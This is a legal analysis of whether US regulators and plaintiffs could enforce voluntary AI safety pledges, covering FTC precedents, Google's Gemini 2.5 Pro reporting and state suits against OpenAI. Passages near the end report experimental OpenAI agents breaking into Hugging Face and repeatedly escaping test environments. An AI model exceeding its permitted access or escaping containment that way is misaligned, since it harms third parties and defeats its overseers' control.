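Lawyers who think the FTC could enforce AI pledges mostly rely on its privacy cases. The closest cases involve Safe Harbor, a programme that let American companies lawfully receive personal data from the European Union. Joining was voluntary, and companies that joined certified each year to the US Department of Commerce that they followed a set of privacy principles. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its 2016 replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020.

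Kelley Drye counts "numerous cases" against companies that falsely claimed to comply with one programme or the other. Hunton, another law firm, noted in 2011 that most of the early cases concerned organisations that still claimed to be members after their certifications had lapsed. These cases were simple because the FTC needed only to compare a company's website with the government's records. The nearest AI equivalent would be a company that falsely claimed to have signed the Seoul commitments, and few people doubt that the FTC could act on that.

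Most of these cases ended in settlements, but in 2019 the FTC ruled against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users. It found that the company had deceived consumers, partly by claiming to participate in Privacy Shield after its certification had lapsed. The ruling was uncontested, as Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint.

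#### Google Buzz

The FTC's case over Google Buzz went further, because Google actually was a member of Safe Harbor. Google launched Buzz, a social network, inside Gmail in 2010. According to the FTC's 2011 settlement announcement, Gmail users could decline Buzz by clicking "Nah, go to my inbox", but some who did were enrolled in parts of it anyway. Google also did not adequately tell people who joined that Buzz would by default reveal whom they emailed most. Thousands complained, including people whose contacts were patients or former spouses.

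The FTC alleged that Google had broken two kinds of promise. Google's privacy policy had said it would ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose, but it allegedly used Gmail information for a social network without asking. Google had also said it followed the Safe Harbor principles, which required it to give people notice and a choice before such a change. This was the first time the FTC had accused a company of violating the substance of the Safe Harbor privacy requirements.

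Google settled without admitting it had broken the law. It agreed to set up a privacy programme and to have outside auditors check it every two years for 20 years. It also agreed not to misrepresent its compliance with Safe Harbor or similar programmes.

#### The Safari settlement

Google faced new government allegations within a year. It had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block a Google advertising cookie, a small file that tracks which websites somebody visits. According to the government, Google then used hidden code to get round those settings. The code imitated a user submitting a form, which led Safari to accept a first cookie and then others.

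Google had also said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code of conduct requires members to describe on their websites how they collect data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2012), filed at the FTC's request, alleges in a separate count that Google misrepresented its compliance with this code by claiming to follow it without disclosing what it was doing to Safari users.

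This is probably the best precedent for an AI pledge. No statute required Google to follow the advertising code, and the government went to court partly because Google had said that it did. But the government accused Google of violating its Buzz settlement, rather than bringing a new case under Section 5, and the code may have had little to do with the outcome. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, and four of the five commissioners defended that amount by pointing to what Google had told Safari users about avoiding targeted advertising, according to the FTC's announcement.

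Google denied any violation, which led the fifth commissioner to dissent. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, then asked the court to reject the settlement, arguing among other things that Google should have to admit liability. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in November 2012. In her *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*, she considered only whether it was "fair, adequate and reasonable", and did not decide whether Google had broken the advertising code or deceived anybody.

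The FTC has long treated false claims about voluntary codes as deceptive, and companies as rich as Google have settled. But neither Google case required a court to decide whether the FTC was right. An AI company with a large legal budget and a vaguer promise might go to court instead of settling.

### What a company would say in its defence

A signatory's lawyers might first argue that the company made its promise to the president, not to customers. The FTC's policy on deception covers only commercial speech, as the agency noted in 2016, citing its decision in a case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The factors in that decision include whether the speech refers to a specific product, whether it describes the product's qualities, and whether the speaker had a commercial motive. A chief executive who talks about responsible innovation at an event with the president may not be promoting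 a specific product.

The defence is much weaker once the company repeats the pledge on its own website, especially next to a product. Safe Harbor members also made their formal promise to a government department, but the FTC still acted on what they told the public. A company's product page would therefore give the FTC a stronger case than a White House fact sheet.

#### Do customers care about safety testing?

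The company might also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its safety tests. The FTC would start by presuming that express claims and safety claims matter to consumers' choices, but the presumption about safety fits some AI promises better than others. The FTC called safety "an issue of great significance to consumers" when discussing Firestone's tyres, which protect the people who buy them. A test of whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon mostly protects people other than the customer. A customer might be glad the company ran the test but still have bought the product without it.

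Other tests matter more directly to users. Somebody deciding whether to let an AI agent read her email would surely want to know whether experts had checked that it doesn't leak private messages. That information would be material even if she had already paid for the agent, because materiality covers how people use a product as well as whether they buy it. The FTC also doesn't require people to have a good reason for their preferences, such as preferring to buy from a developer they think is responsible. A reliable survey could establish that many people have that preference, and so could testimony from business customers who ask for safety reports before they sign a contract.

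#### Promises about the future

A harder problem is that most of the commitments are about the future. A promise to test next year's models is neither true nor false on the day a company makes it. A common legal view is that such a promise is misleading only if the company did not mean to keep it or had no reasonable basis for expecting to. If a court took that view, the FTC would have to investigate what the company intended and expected in July 2023.

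The FTC has not usually limited itself in this way. In 1983 it listed "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it had found deceptive. One of its examples was Jay Norris, a mail-order seller that guaranteed "immediate and prompt" delivery and did not consistently provide it. The privacy policy in the Buzz case was also a promise about the future, since Google had said it would ask for consent if it changed how it used people's information. But Jay Norris's customers had paid for goods that came with a guarantee, and Gmail's users had handed over their information under the policy. A White House pledge is less closely tied to any particular purchase.

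The FTC could avoid much of this difficulty by relying on a company's later statements. When a developer writes that it tests every major model with outside experts, or that it is meeting its commitments, it is describing its present conduct, and that description can be false whatever the company intended in 2023. Wang and colleagues found that at least eight signatories had published material about how their conduct related to the commitments, and sometimes disagreed with the companies' claims. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, but did not specify whether the programme covered its AI systems.

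#### Vague wording and honest changes of plan

The net impression test helps the FTC when a company makes a firm promise in one place and qualifies it in another, but much less when the promise is hedged everywhere. An ordinary reader can see that a company that says it will "work toward" sharing information hasn't promised to share any particular piece of it. The FTC also generally doesn't pursue puffery, which means claims too exaggerated for ordinary consumers to take seriously. A promise to help solve society's greatest challenges may come close to puffery.

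Business customers are the most likely to care whether a model has a safety report, which helps establish materiality. But they are also more likely to have lawyers who read the full text, and the FTC would judge a claim aimed at them by what a reasonable business customer would understand. Qualifications that an ordinary user would miss could therefore protect a company that sells mainly to banks.

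Companies also change their plans for good reasons. A developer might promise a certain test, discover that it predicts nothing, and replace it with a better one. It would be strange to call that deceptive if the company explained the change before customers relied on the old promise. But if the company quietly drops the test and leaves the promise on its website for another year, new customers will read a statement that is no longer true.

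### Which of the eight commitments could the FTC prove a company had broken?

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what the signatories of the 2023 commitments did. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%.

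A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish anything about what they do. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence of a breach for some commitments than for others. The table lists the commitments roughly from the easiest breach to prove to the hardest, with average scores from Wang and colleagues.

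| Commitment | Average score | What would show a breach | How provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 64% | No report for a major release, or a report without the promised contents | High, because anyone can look |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | No bounty, contest or prize that covers AI systems | High, because a secret bounty would be useless |
| Labels for AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Output from a covered system with no label or watermark | Medium, because anyone can test the output but the text sets no deadline |
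| Internal and external testing | 35% | Company records showing that no outside expert took part | Medium, because no testing is clear but too little testing is not |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Access for staff who did not need it, or no programme against insider threats | Medium, because the duties are specific but the evidence is secret |
| Information sharing | 53% | Failure to join any forum for sharing standards | Low, because companies only "work toward" most of it |
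| Research on social harms | 55% | Almost no work on the subject | Low, because the text sets no amount |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Almost no work on the subject | Very low |

The promise of public reporting is the best candidate for a case. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Failing to publish an evaluation is close to a breach in itself, because the companies promised to publish them. A company could still argue that its model was not powerful enough to fall within the commitments. That argument would be strongest for the September 2023 signatories, whose promises cover only models more powerful than the company's own previous best.

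The commitment on rewards for reporting flaws is nearly as easy to check. Eight companies scored zero on it. They would struggle to claim that they had an unpublicised programme, because such programmes are meant to encourage outsiders to report flaws. But several of these companies build few models of their own, so they could reply that they had no system within scope.

Companies had their lowest average score on the security of model weights, but that commitment would be a poor place for the FTC to start. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir scores zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. Companies have an obvious reason not to describe their defences in public, so the FTC would have to demand internal records before it knew whether it had a case.

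A high score can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks on labelling AI-generated content, but many of them make no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged about 84%.

The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, and Wang and colleagues blame much of this on ambiguous wording. They found the promises about social harms especially hard to judge. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. If two researchers with the same documents disagreed about what a promise required, a company could plausibly argue that consumers had no clear expectation of what it would do.

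### How would the test apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, which normally describes a model's safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with three pledges Google had accepted: the 2023 White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. All three include public reporting on a model's capabilities and limitations.

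According to TIME, a short model card appeared 22 days after the release. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations. It reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Three more have since signed it.

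Google gave several answers over those months. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day the head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". When the card came out, Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported. In August Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

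#### Was anything likely to mislead?

The obvious claim is that Google promised a report with each major release and did not provide one. Google's best defence is that it did publish the report, though late, and that the pledges set no deadline. A reasonable person might well expect the report on launch day, because information about a model's limits is most useful before people rely on it. But a 22-day delay is not very long, and Google's statement that a report was forthcoming turned out to be true. The parliamentarians also asked Google to commit to a set timeline for future reports, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

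The "experimental" label is a less convincing defence. Within days of the release, Google offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. An FTC lawyer would argue that the net impression was of an ordinary product launch. Still, Google did tell users through the label that the model was unfinished, so it is hard to see the label as part of a deception.

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* puts more weight on outside testing. The Seoul signatories promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, and Google did not answer when reporters asked whether any government had tested the model. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google may have been in breach of the pledge for as long as it stayed silent, but silence deceives people only if it leaves them with a false belief,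 and somebody who read that Google had declined to answer would probably have become suspicious instead.

Google's later answer is a better target for the FTC. In August the company said its models undergo rigorous safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Many readers would assume that the institute had examined the model before its release. When TIME asked, Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. The August statement may be literally true, because development continued after March, and Google's reply to TIME corrected the likely misunderstanding. But if a company put the same statement on a product page without the correction, the FTC would have a reasonable argument that the net impression was misleading.

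#### Who would have relied on it, and would they have cared?

Most people who opened the Gemini app in March 2025 had probably never heard of the Seoul commitments. The FTC would have a stronger case if it focused on businesses and software developers deciding whether to build products on the model, since they are used to reading model cards and might have expected one. It could then rely on its presumption that safety claims are material.

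Google could try to rebut the presumption by citing the number of people who used the model without a report. That evidence is weaker if those users didn't know the report was missing. But the FTC would still want to find at least a few customers who would have waited or chosen another model if they had known, and the press reports don't mention any.

The delay alone would probably not have made a strong deception case. But Google is unusually exposed because the Buzz order forbids it to misrepresent how far it complies with "any privacy, security, or any other compliance program sponsored by the government". FTC orders of this kind normally last at least 20 years, so it should still be in force. If the Seoul commitments count as such a programme, a false claim to be fulfilling them could violate the order as well as Section 5. Google would reply that the order came out of a privacy case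 and that the Seoul commitments, unlike Safe Harbor, have no certification or membership rules. No court seems to have decided how broadly the quoted wording applies.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same spring and announced that it would not publish a safety report for the model, because other OpenAI models outperformed it and it was "not a frontier model". If the 2023 commitments cover every model more powerful than GPT-4, as their list of examples suggests, this was a clearer breach than Google's delay. But because OpenAI had told the public there would be no report, the FTC would struggle to find anyone who used GPT-4.1 believing that one existed.

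## Would the FTC or a state attorney general bring a case, and what could they win?

As of early December 2026, no public enforcer is known to have charged a company with breaking a government-brokered AI pledge. The closest matters are an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic and a group of state lawsuits against OpenAI. These seem to concern safety failures and the companies' own assurances more than the commitments they accepted at the White House or in Seoul.

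The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the legal theory is wrong. FTC investigations are usually confidential, and the agency can close one without telling the public. In July 2023, about a week before OpenAI accepted the White House commitments, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating the company over false statements about people and its handling of data. No public charge seems to have followed. An enforcer also has to consider what a case would achieve, which for the FTC is often an order without a fine.

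### What the FTC could win

An ordinary FTC deception case has up to four steps:

1. The FTC investigates, and can demand documents and testimony.
2. It issues a complaint. Most companies settle around this point. The others defend themselves before an administrative judge and then the commissioners, and can appeal to a federal court.
3. If the company loses or settles, it comes under an order to stop the deceptive practice, which often lasts 20 years. There is normally no fine.
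4. If the company breaks the order, the government can ask a court for civil penalties. The maximum is more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

A signatory that falsely claimed to have used outside testers could lose its case and pay no penalty. The FTC can seek a penalty if a company knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, or knows the FTC has already ruled against the same practice. But no FTC rule covers AI safety pledges, and settlements don't count as rulings. The 2019 ruling against Cambridge Analytica might count, but it concerned a false claim to belong to a programme, so it would be hard to apply to a false claim about testing.

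Refunds are also harder to get than they used to be. For decades the FTC sued directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek an injunction, and judges often ordered companies to repay consumers as well. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), unanimously holding that Section 13(b) did not allow a lower court to order the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, Samuel Levine (2023), called the decision a "major blow" in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*.

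The FTC still has a slower way to get refunds. After it wins an order, it can sue for money if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that claimed to have run a safety test it never ran would probably meet that standard, but one that misread an ambiguous pledge probably would not. The size of the refund would also be hard to decide, because a customer who paid $20 a month for a chatbot did get one, and it's unclear how much less it was worth to her without the test.

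Companies can still agree to pay when they settle. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay a total of $930,000. The FTC alleged that they told customers an AI marketing service could target advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices, when it used email lists bought from data brokers.

The terms of an order might matter more than the money. Google had to accept outside privacy audits for 20 years after the Buzz case, and an order about safety testing could require a testing programme with outside assessors. The company would then have a legal duty to do roughly what it had promised voluntarily. But the FTC would be suing over a false statement, so the company might offer to withdraw the statement instead. An order that only banned false claims about testing would let the company stop testing, as long as it was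 honest about it.

#### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

Facebook's case shows how much the second violation can cost. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. It also accused Facebook of falsely claiming to comply with Safe Harbor, the voluntary data-transfer programme. Facebook settled and paid nothing. The FTC's final order, issued in August 2012, banned misrepresentations about privacy and required a privacy programme with regular outside audits.

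The FTC investigated Facebook again after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, partly by misleading users about whether apps their friends used could collect their data. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement was too lenient.

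The seven-year gap would be a serious problem in AI, where a developer may replace its flagship model several times a year. The second step can come sooner, as it did for Google after Buzz, but Google's penalty was far smaller. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent, are already under orders, so in principle the government could seek penalties from them without waiting for a second offence. But Meta's order is about privacy and probably wouldn't cover a false claim about testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to be under comparable orders.

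### How the FTC's attitude has changed

Levine gave his speech on 19 September 2023 at the annual conference of the National Advertising Division, through which American advertisers police one another's claims. The first companies had accepted the White House commitments two months earlier. Levine did not mention the commitments, but he spent the last part of the speech warning against letting AI companies regulate themselves.

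The warning drew on the history of internet privacy. In 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law. It dropped the request less than 18 months later and concentrated on making companies follow their own privacy policies. About a decade after that, it asked again, but Congress had still not passed a general privacy law when Levine spoke. He called these choices "grave mistakes".

Levine thought self-regulation could succeed if it had clear objectives, an independent body to write and enforce the rules, and, most importantly, a law in the background with an outside enforcer such as the FTC. He thought his hosts met these conditions and AI companies did not. For example, he said there was no consensus on how AI developers should report their systems' vulnerabilities and limitations, although the companies had promised the White House they would report them. If he was right, such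 a promise would be harder to enforce, because the FTC and the company could disagree about what an adequate report contains.

In January 2024, FTC staff published a blog post telling AI companies to uphold their privacy and confidentiality commitments. The post was about companies that sell access to models and receive their customers' data. The staff warned that these companies must keep their promises to customers wherever they make them, including in marketing material, and noted that the FTC had forced companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. The post is not binding and is about data, but much the same argument would apply to a promise about safety testing on a product page.

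#### The Rytr reversal

The Trump administration wanted the FTC to be more careful about burdening AI companies, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it told the agency to review investigations begun under Biden. The plan also called for the FTC to review existing orders and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The FTC had alleged in 2024 that the tool gave users the means to deceive people, and the order barred Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews. DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC decided its complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone, or that Rytr knew or should have known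 that its customers would use the tool unlawfully.

This reversal barely weakens the case for enforcing pledges. The FTC rejected the idea that a company is responsible for what its customers might do with a general tool, but a company that lies about its safety tests has misled people itself. DiResta, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, finds that the agency has continued to pursue false claims about AI products, including those of Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado allegedly said it had developed the detector with a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model was mainly suited to academic writing. The FTC had to compare a technical claim with how the company had built the product, and it would have to make a similar comparison if a developer lied about its safety tests.

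But Workado is a much easier target than Google or OpenAI. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter from a technology policy think tank to the FTC's two remaining commissioners, noted that the agency's website listed only thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI. None appeared to have led to a decision on the merits. If a large developer refused to settle, a judge would probably be considering these arguments for the first time.

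#### The 2026 proposal on accuracy

The most ambitious use of deception law under Trump concerns the accuracy of AI outputs and has little to do with safety. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposal, which it published a few days later as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Trump had ordered the agency to write it, mainly to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

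The FTC argues in the proposal that AI companies sell their systems as tools for solving problems as well as possible, so users reasonably expect the systems to aim for accurate answers. A company that secretly trained its model to favour an ideological goal could deceive its users, even if it had never expressly promised not to. A disclosure could protect the company only if it were prominent enough to change what users expect.

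Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this a fairly aggressive theory. Users might also reasonably expect a chatbot to keep their data secure, or to recommend products without favouring advertisers, and the same reasoning could turn those expectations into implied claims. Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, also notes that the FTC once rejected a less aggressive theory. In *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the agency's staff argued that offering a product implied it had a basic level of safety. The commissioners replied that treating a seller's silence as deceptive would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". They found the practice unfair instead.

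That old decision makes express safety pledges more useful to an enforcer. If selling a chatbot doesn't by itself imply that it is safe, the FTC needs to find a safety claim by the company, and a pledge repeated on a product page is an obvious place to look. But the 2026 proposal is about what users expect of a model's answers, while most pledges are about how a company tests, secures and reports on its models, so a developer could break its promise to hire outside testers and still sell an accurate chatbot.

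The proposal's critics mostly object that it would involve the government in judging speech. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the FTC cannot enforce a claim of accuracy or objectivity without deciding what is accurate or objective, which the First Amendment generally forbids for non-commercial speech. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman refused to investigate whether the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to do it without evaluating the news. They also argue that OpenAI's statement that it is working hard to make its systems more reliable is merely an aspiration.

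The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) reaches a similar conclusion from what developers tell their users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warn that their systems make mistakes, so ICLE doubts that a reasonable customer would expect perfect accuracy or neutrality. It thinks a deception case needs a concrete claim that matters to consumers, and it accepts that the FTC may investigate whether AI companies honour such claims.

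Even if both groups are right, the FTC could enforce the more specific safety pledges. It can check, without judging anyone's opinions, whether a company published a report or hired an outside tester. The criticisms are more damaging to a case over a promise to "prioritize" research on social harms, which sounds much like the aspirations TechFreedom has in mind.

#### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

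Moriarty predicted in July that the current FTC was unlikely to take tough action against AI companies. Then the public learned that experimental OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, and the agency's tone changed. By the end of September it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation had started earlier in the year. The FTC was therefore probably already investigating on 29 September, when Trump left it off his list of agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October.

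The investigation reportedly covers controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion column for an association of privacy professionals, adds that the FTC can also enforce commitments like those in the 2026 White House Accord, but he doesn't explain how. The FTC can't use the accord in a case over the Hugging Face attack, which happened about two months before anybody signed it. It could use the accord against a signatory whose model broke into another company's systems today, if the signatory had also told customers that it was complying with the accord.

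But the FTC might not need a promise. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a narrow view of unfairness, and in his Rytr dissent he insisted on proof of real injury. A break-in at a real company is much better evidence of injury than the fake reviews that Rytr's customers might have written. On 25 September, Ferguson rejected the idea that a company can blame its AI agents for their actions, comparing an agent to a tool that does what somebody tells it to.

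### Would a state attorney general go first?

State attorneys general are more likely than the FTC to bring the first case over a broken pledge. Their consumer-protection laws are similar to Section 5, as Kelley Drye pointed out in 2023, but many allow a fine for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and Arizona allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation.

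These amounts add up quickly when a company has many customers. California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million. The trial judge set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of violations, many of them individual pieces of marketing. A false safety claim on a popular chatbot's website could reach far more people, although judges have considerable discretion over how to count violations and how large a penalty to set for each.

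The states have also been quicker than the FTC to sue over safety claims. Attorneys general in Utah, Texas and Arkansas took action against Snap for claiming that its chatbot, My AI, was safe for young users. They alleged that the chatbot would explain how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent. The FTC referred its own complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over Ferguson's dissent, and that complaint has never become public.

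In August 2025, 44 attorneys general also wrote to leading AI companies about harm to children, warning that they would hold companies accountable for knowingly causing it. That December, dozens sent another letter about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions, asking companies to commit to safeguards including independent audits. Such a letter creates no legal duty, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a danger. That matters in a state like Arizona, which fines only wilful violations. A company that agreed in writing to an audit would also be making that promise to officials who can sue over misleading claims.

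#### The cases against OpenAI

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over safety concerns, particularly about young users, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). Arizona alleges that OpenAI deceived residents about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*).

California's lawsuit followed in November and is closer to the subject of the government-brokered pledges because it concerns how OpenAI tests its most advanced models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. California alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, with strong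 monitoring and secure test environments. The state calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

In that opening account, California relies on OpenAI's own descriptions of its safeguards and does not mention the White House or Seoul commitments. This is probably sensible, because those descriptions concern what OpenAI does now, not what it intended in 2023. The pledges could still be useful background. OpenAI publicly promised in 2023 to test its systems for dangerous capabilities, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that customers don't care about such tests.

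California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which roughly means endangering the community. That claim doesn't depend on any false statement, so the state could win on it even if the judge decided that nobody had relied on OpenAI's assurances. The lawsuit's remedies include civil penalties and an injunction, so a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

Rob Bonta, the attorney general who brought the case, also accepted OpenAI's undertakings when it reorganised in 2025. He alleges that OpenAI has answered his office's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These allegations have not yet gone to trial.

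#### Could Washington stop the states?

The Trump administration has tried several times to override, or "pre-empt", state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation, and an attempt to add the moratorium to a defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and led to the FTC's proposal on accuracy.

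The FTC's main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, although the state had replaced the original version before the proposal came out. The FTC argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides any state law that conflicts with it. This is true, but it leaves open whether any state law does conflict, and Moriarty noticed that the agency hardly tried to show that one did. A company could have complied with both Colorado's old law and the FTC Act by disclosing what it was doing.

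ICLE supports a national AI policy but finds the preemption argument weak. Courts have long let state consumer-protection laws operate alongside the FTC Act, and ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both. TechFreedom's letter cites a Texas decision in which a federal judge noted that the FTC had encouraged state laws against deception because it couldn't deal with every problem alone.

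The argument that federal law pre-empts state law would be especially weak in a case over a broken pledge. A state attorney general would probably sue under a general ban on deception rather than an AI-specific law such as California's frontier-model statute. Federal law also bans deceiving consumers, so the FTC would find it hard to argue that a state undermines that ban by enforcing its own. Congress could still limit the states' powers with a clear statute.

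## Could customers, investors or injured people sue over a broken pledge?

Private plaintiffs could sue over a broken AI pledge under several American laws, but they would have to prove more than the FTC or a state attorney general does. An enforcer has to show that a statement was likely to mislead. A customer would also have to show that she relied on the statement and lost money. An investor would have to show that the statement affected a share price and, in most cases, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. Somebody injured by a model wouldn't have to show that a statement was false, but she would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. Private plaintiffs filed several lawsuits against AI developers in 2026, but none seems to depend on a government-brokered commitment.

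### Customers and false advertising

The best precedent for customers is a 1998 lawsuit against Nike. Earlier that decade, campaigners and journalists had accused the company of profiting from abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its products. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors, saying among other things that factory workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising, alleging that such statements were untrue.

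Nike argued that the First Amendment fully protected its statements because they were part of a public debate. Two lower courts agreed. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is misleading. The majority considered the speaker, the audience and the content: Nike sells shoes, it was writing to people who might buy them, and it was describing its own business, which it was well placed to check. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled for $1.5 million, which went to the Fair Labor Association, a factory-monitoring group that grew out of a partnership convened by the Clinton White House.

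*Kasky* would help a customer answer the argument that an AI pledge is a political statement to the president. A developer that tells businesses how it tests its models is describing its own operations to likely buyers, much as Nike did. The case helps less with the original pledges, because Kasky challenged factual claims, such as what workers earned, and most of the pledges are promises about the future.

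#### Reliance and loss

Kasky didn't claim that he had bought shoes because of Nike's letters, and he didn't need to, because anyone could then sue on behalf of the public. California's voters ended this in 2004 with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice. In the *Tobacco II* cases (2009), the state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff suing over a misleading statement must have relied on it, though in a class action only the named plaintiffs have to prove this. A court today would probably dismiss Kasky's case without considering whether Nike had told the truth.

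A customer can sue over a small loss. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers complained that locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the court held that people who would not have bought them without the label had lost money. An AI customer could make the same argument if she paid for a subscription because the developer said that outside experts had tested the model. She would need to have seen the statement before paying, and few subscribers read safety pages. A bank that asked for a safety report before signing a contract would have a stronger case. Someone who uses a free chatbot has usually lost no money, even if the statement was false.

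A customer who relied on a pledge could still lose for having read too much into it. In *Barber v. Nestlé* (2015), buyers of cat food alleged that some of the fish came from suppliers that used forced labour, although Nestlé's published standards banned it. A federal judge in California dismissed the case, partly because a reasonable reader would not take those standards as a guarantee that every supplier met them. A developer could make the same argument about its vaguer pledges, but less easily about a claim that outside experts had already tested a particular model.

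Many customers have also agreed not to sue in court. When consumers and businesses sued OpenAI and the analytics company Mixpanel over a cyberattack in November 2025, OpenAI asked the court to send them to individual arbitration under its terms of use, according to Alston Privacy. Few lawyers would arbitrate a dispute over a $20 subscription. But California courts don't let a company use an arbitration clause to stop a customer from seeking, in any forum, an injunction that protects the public.

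#### Advocacy groups as plaintiffs

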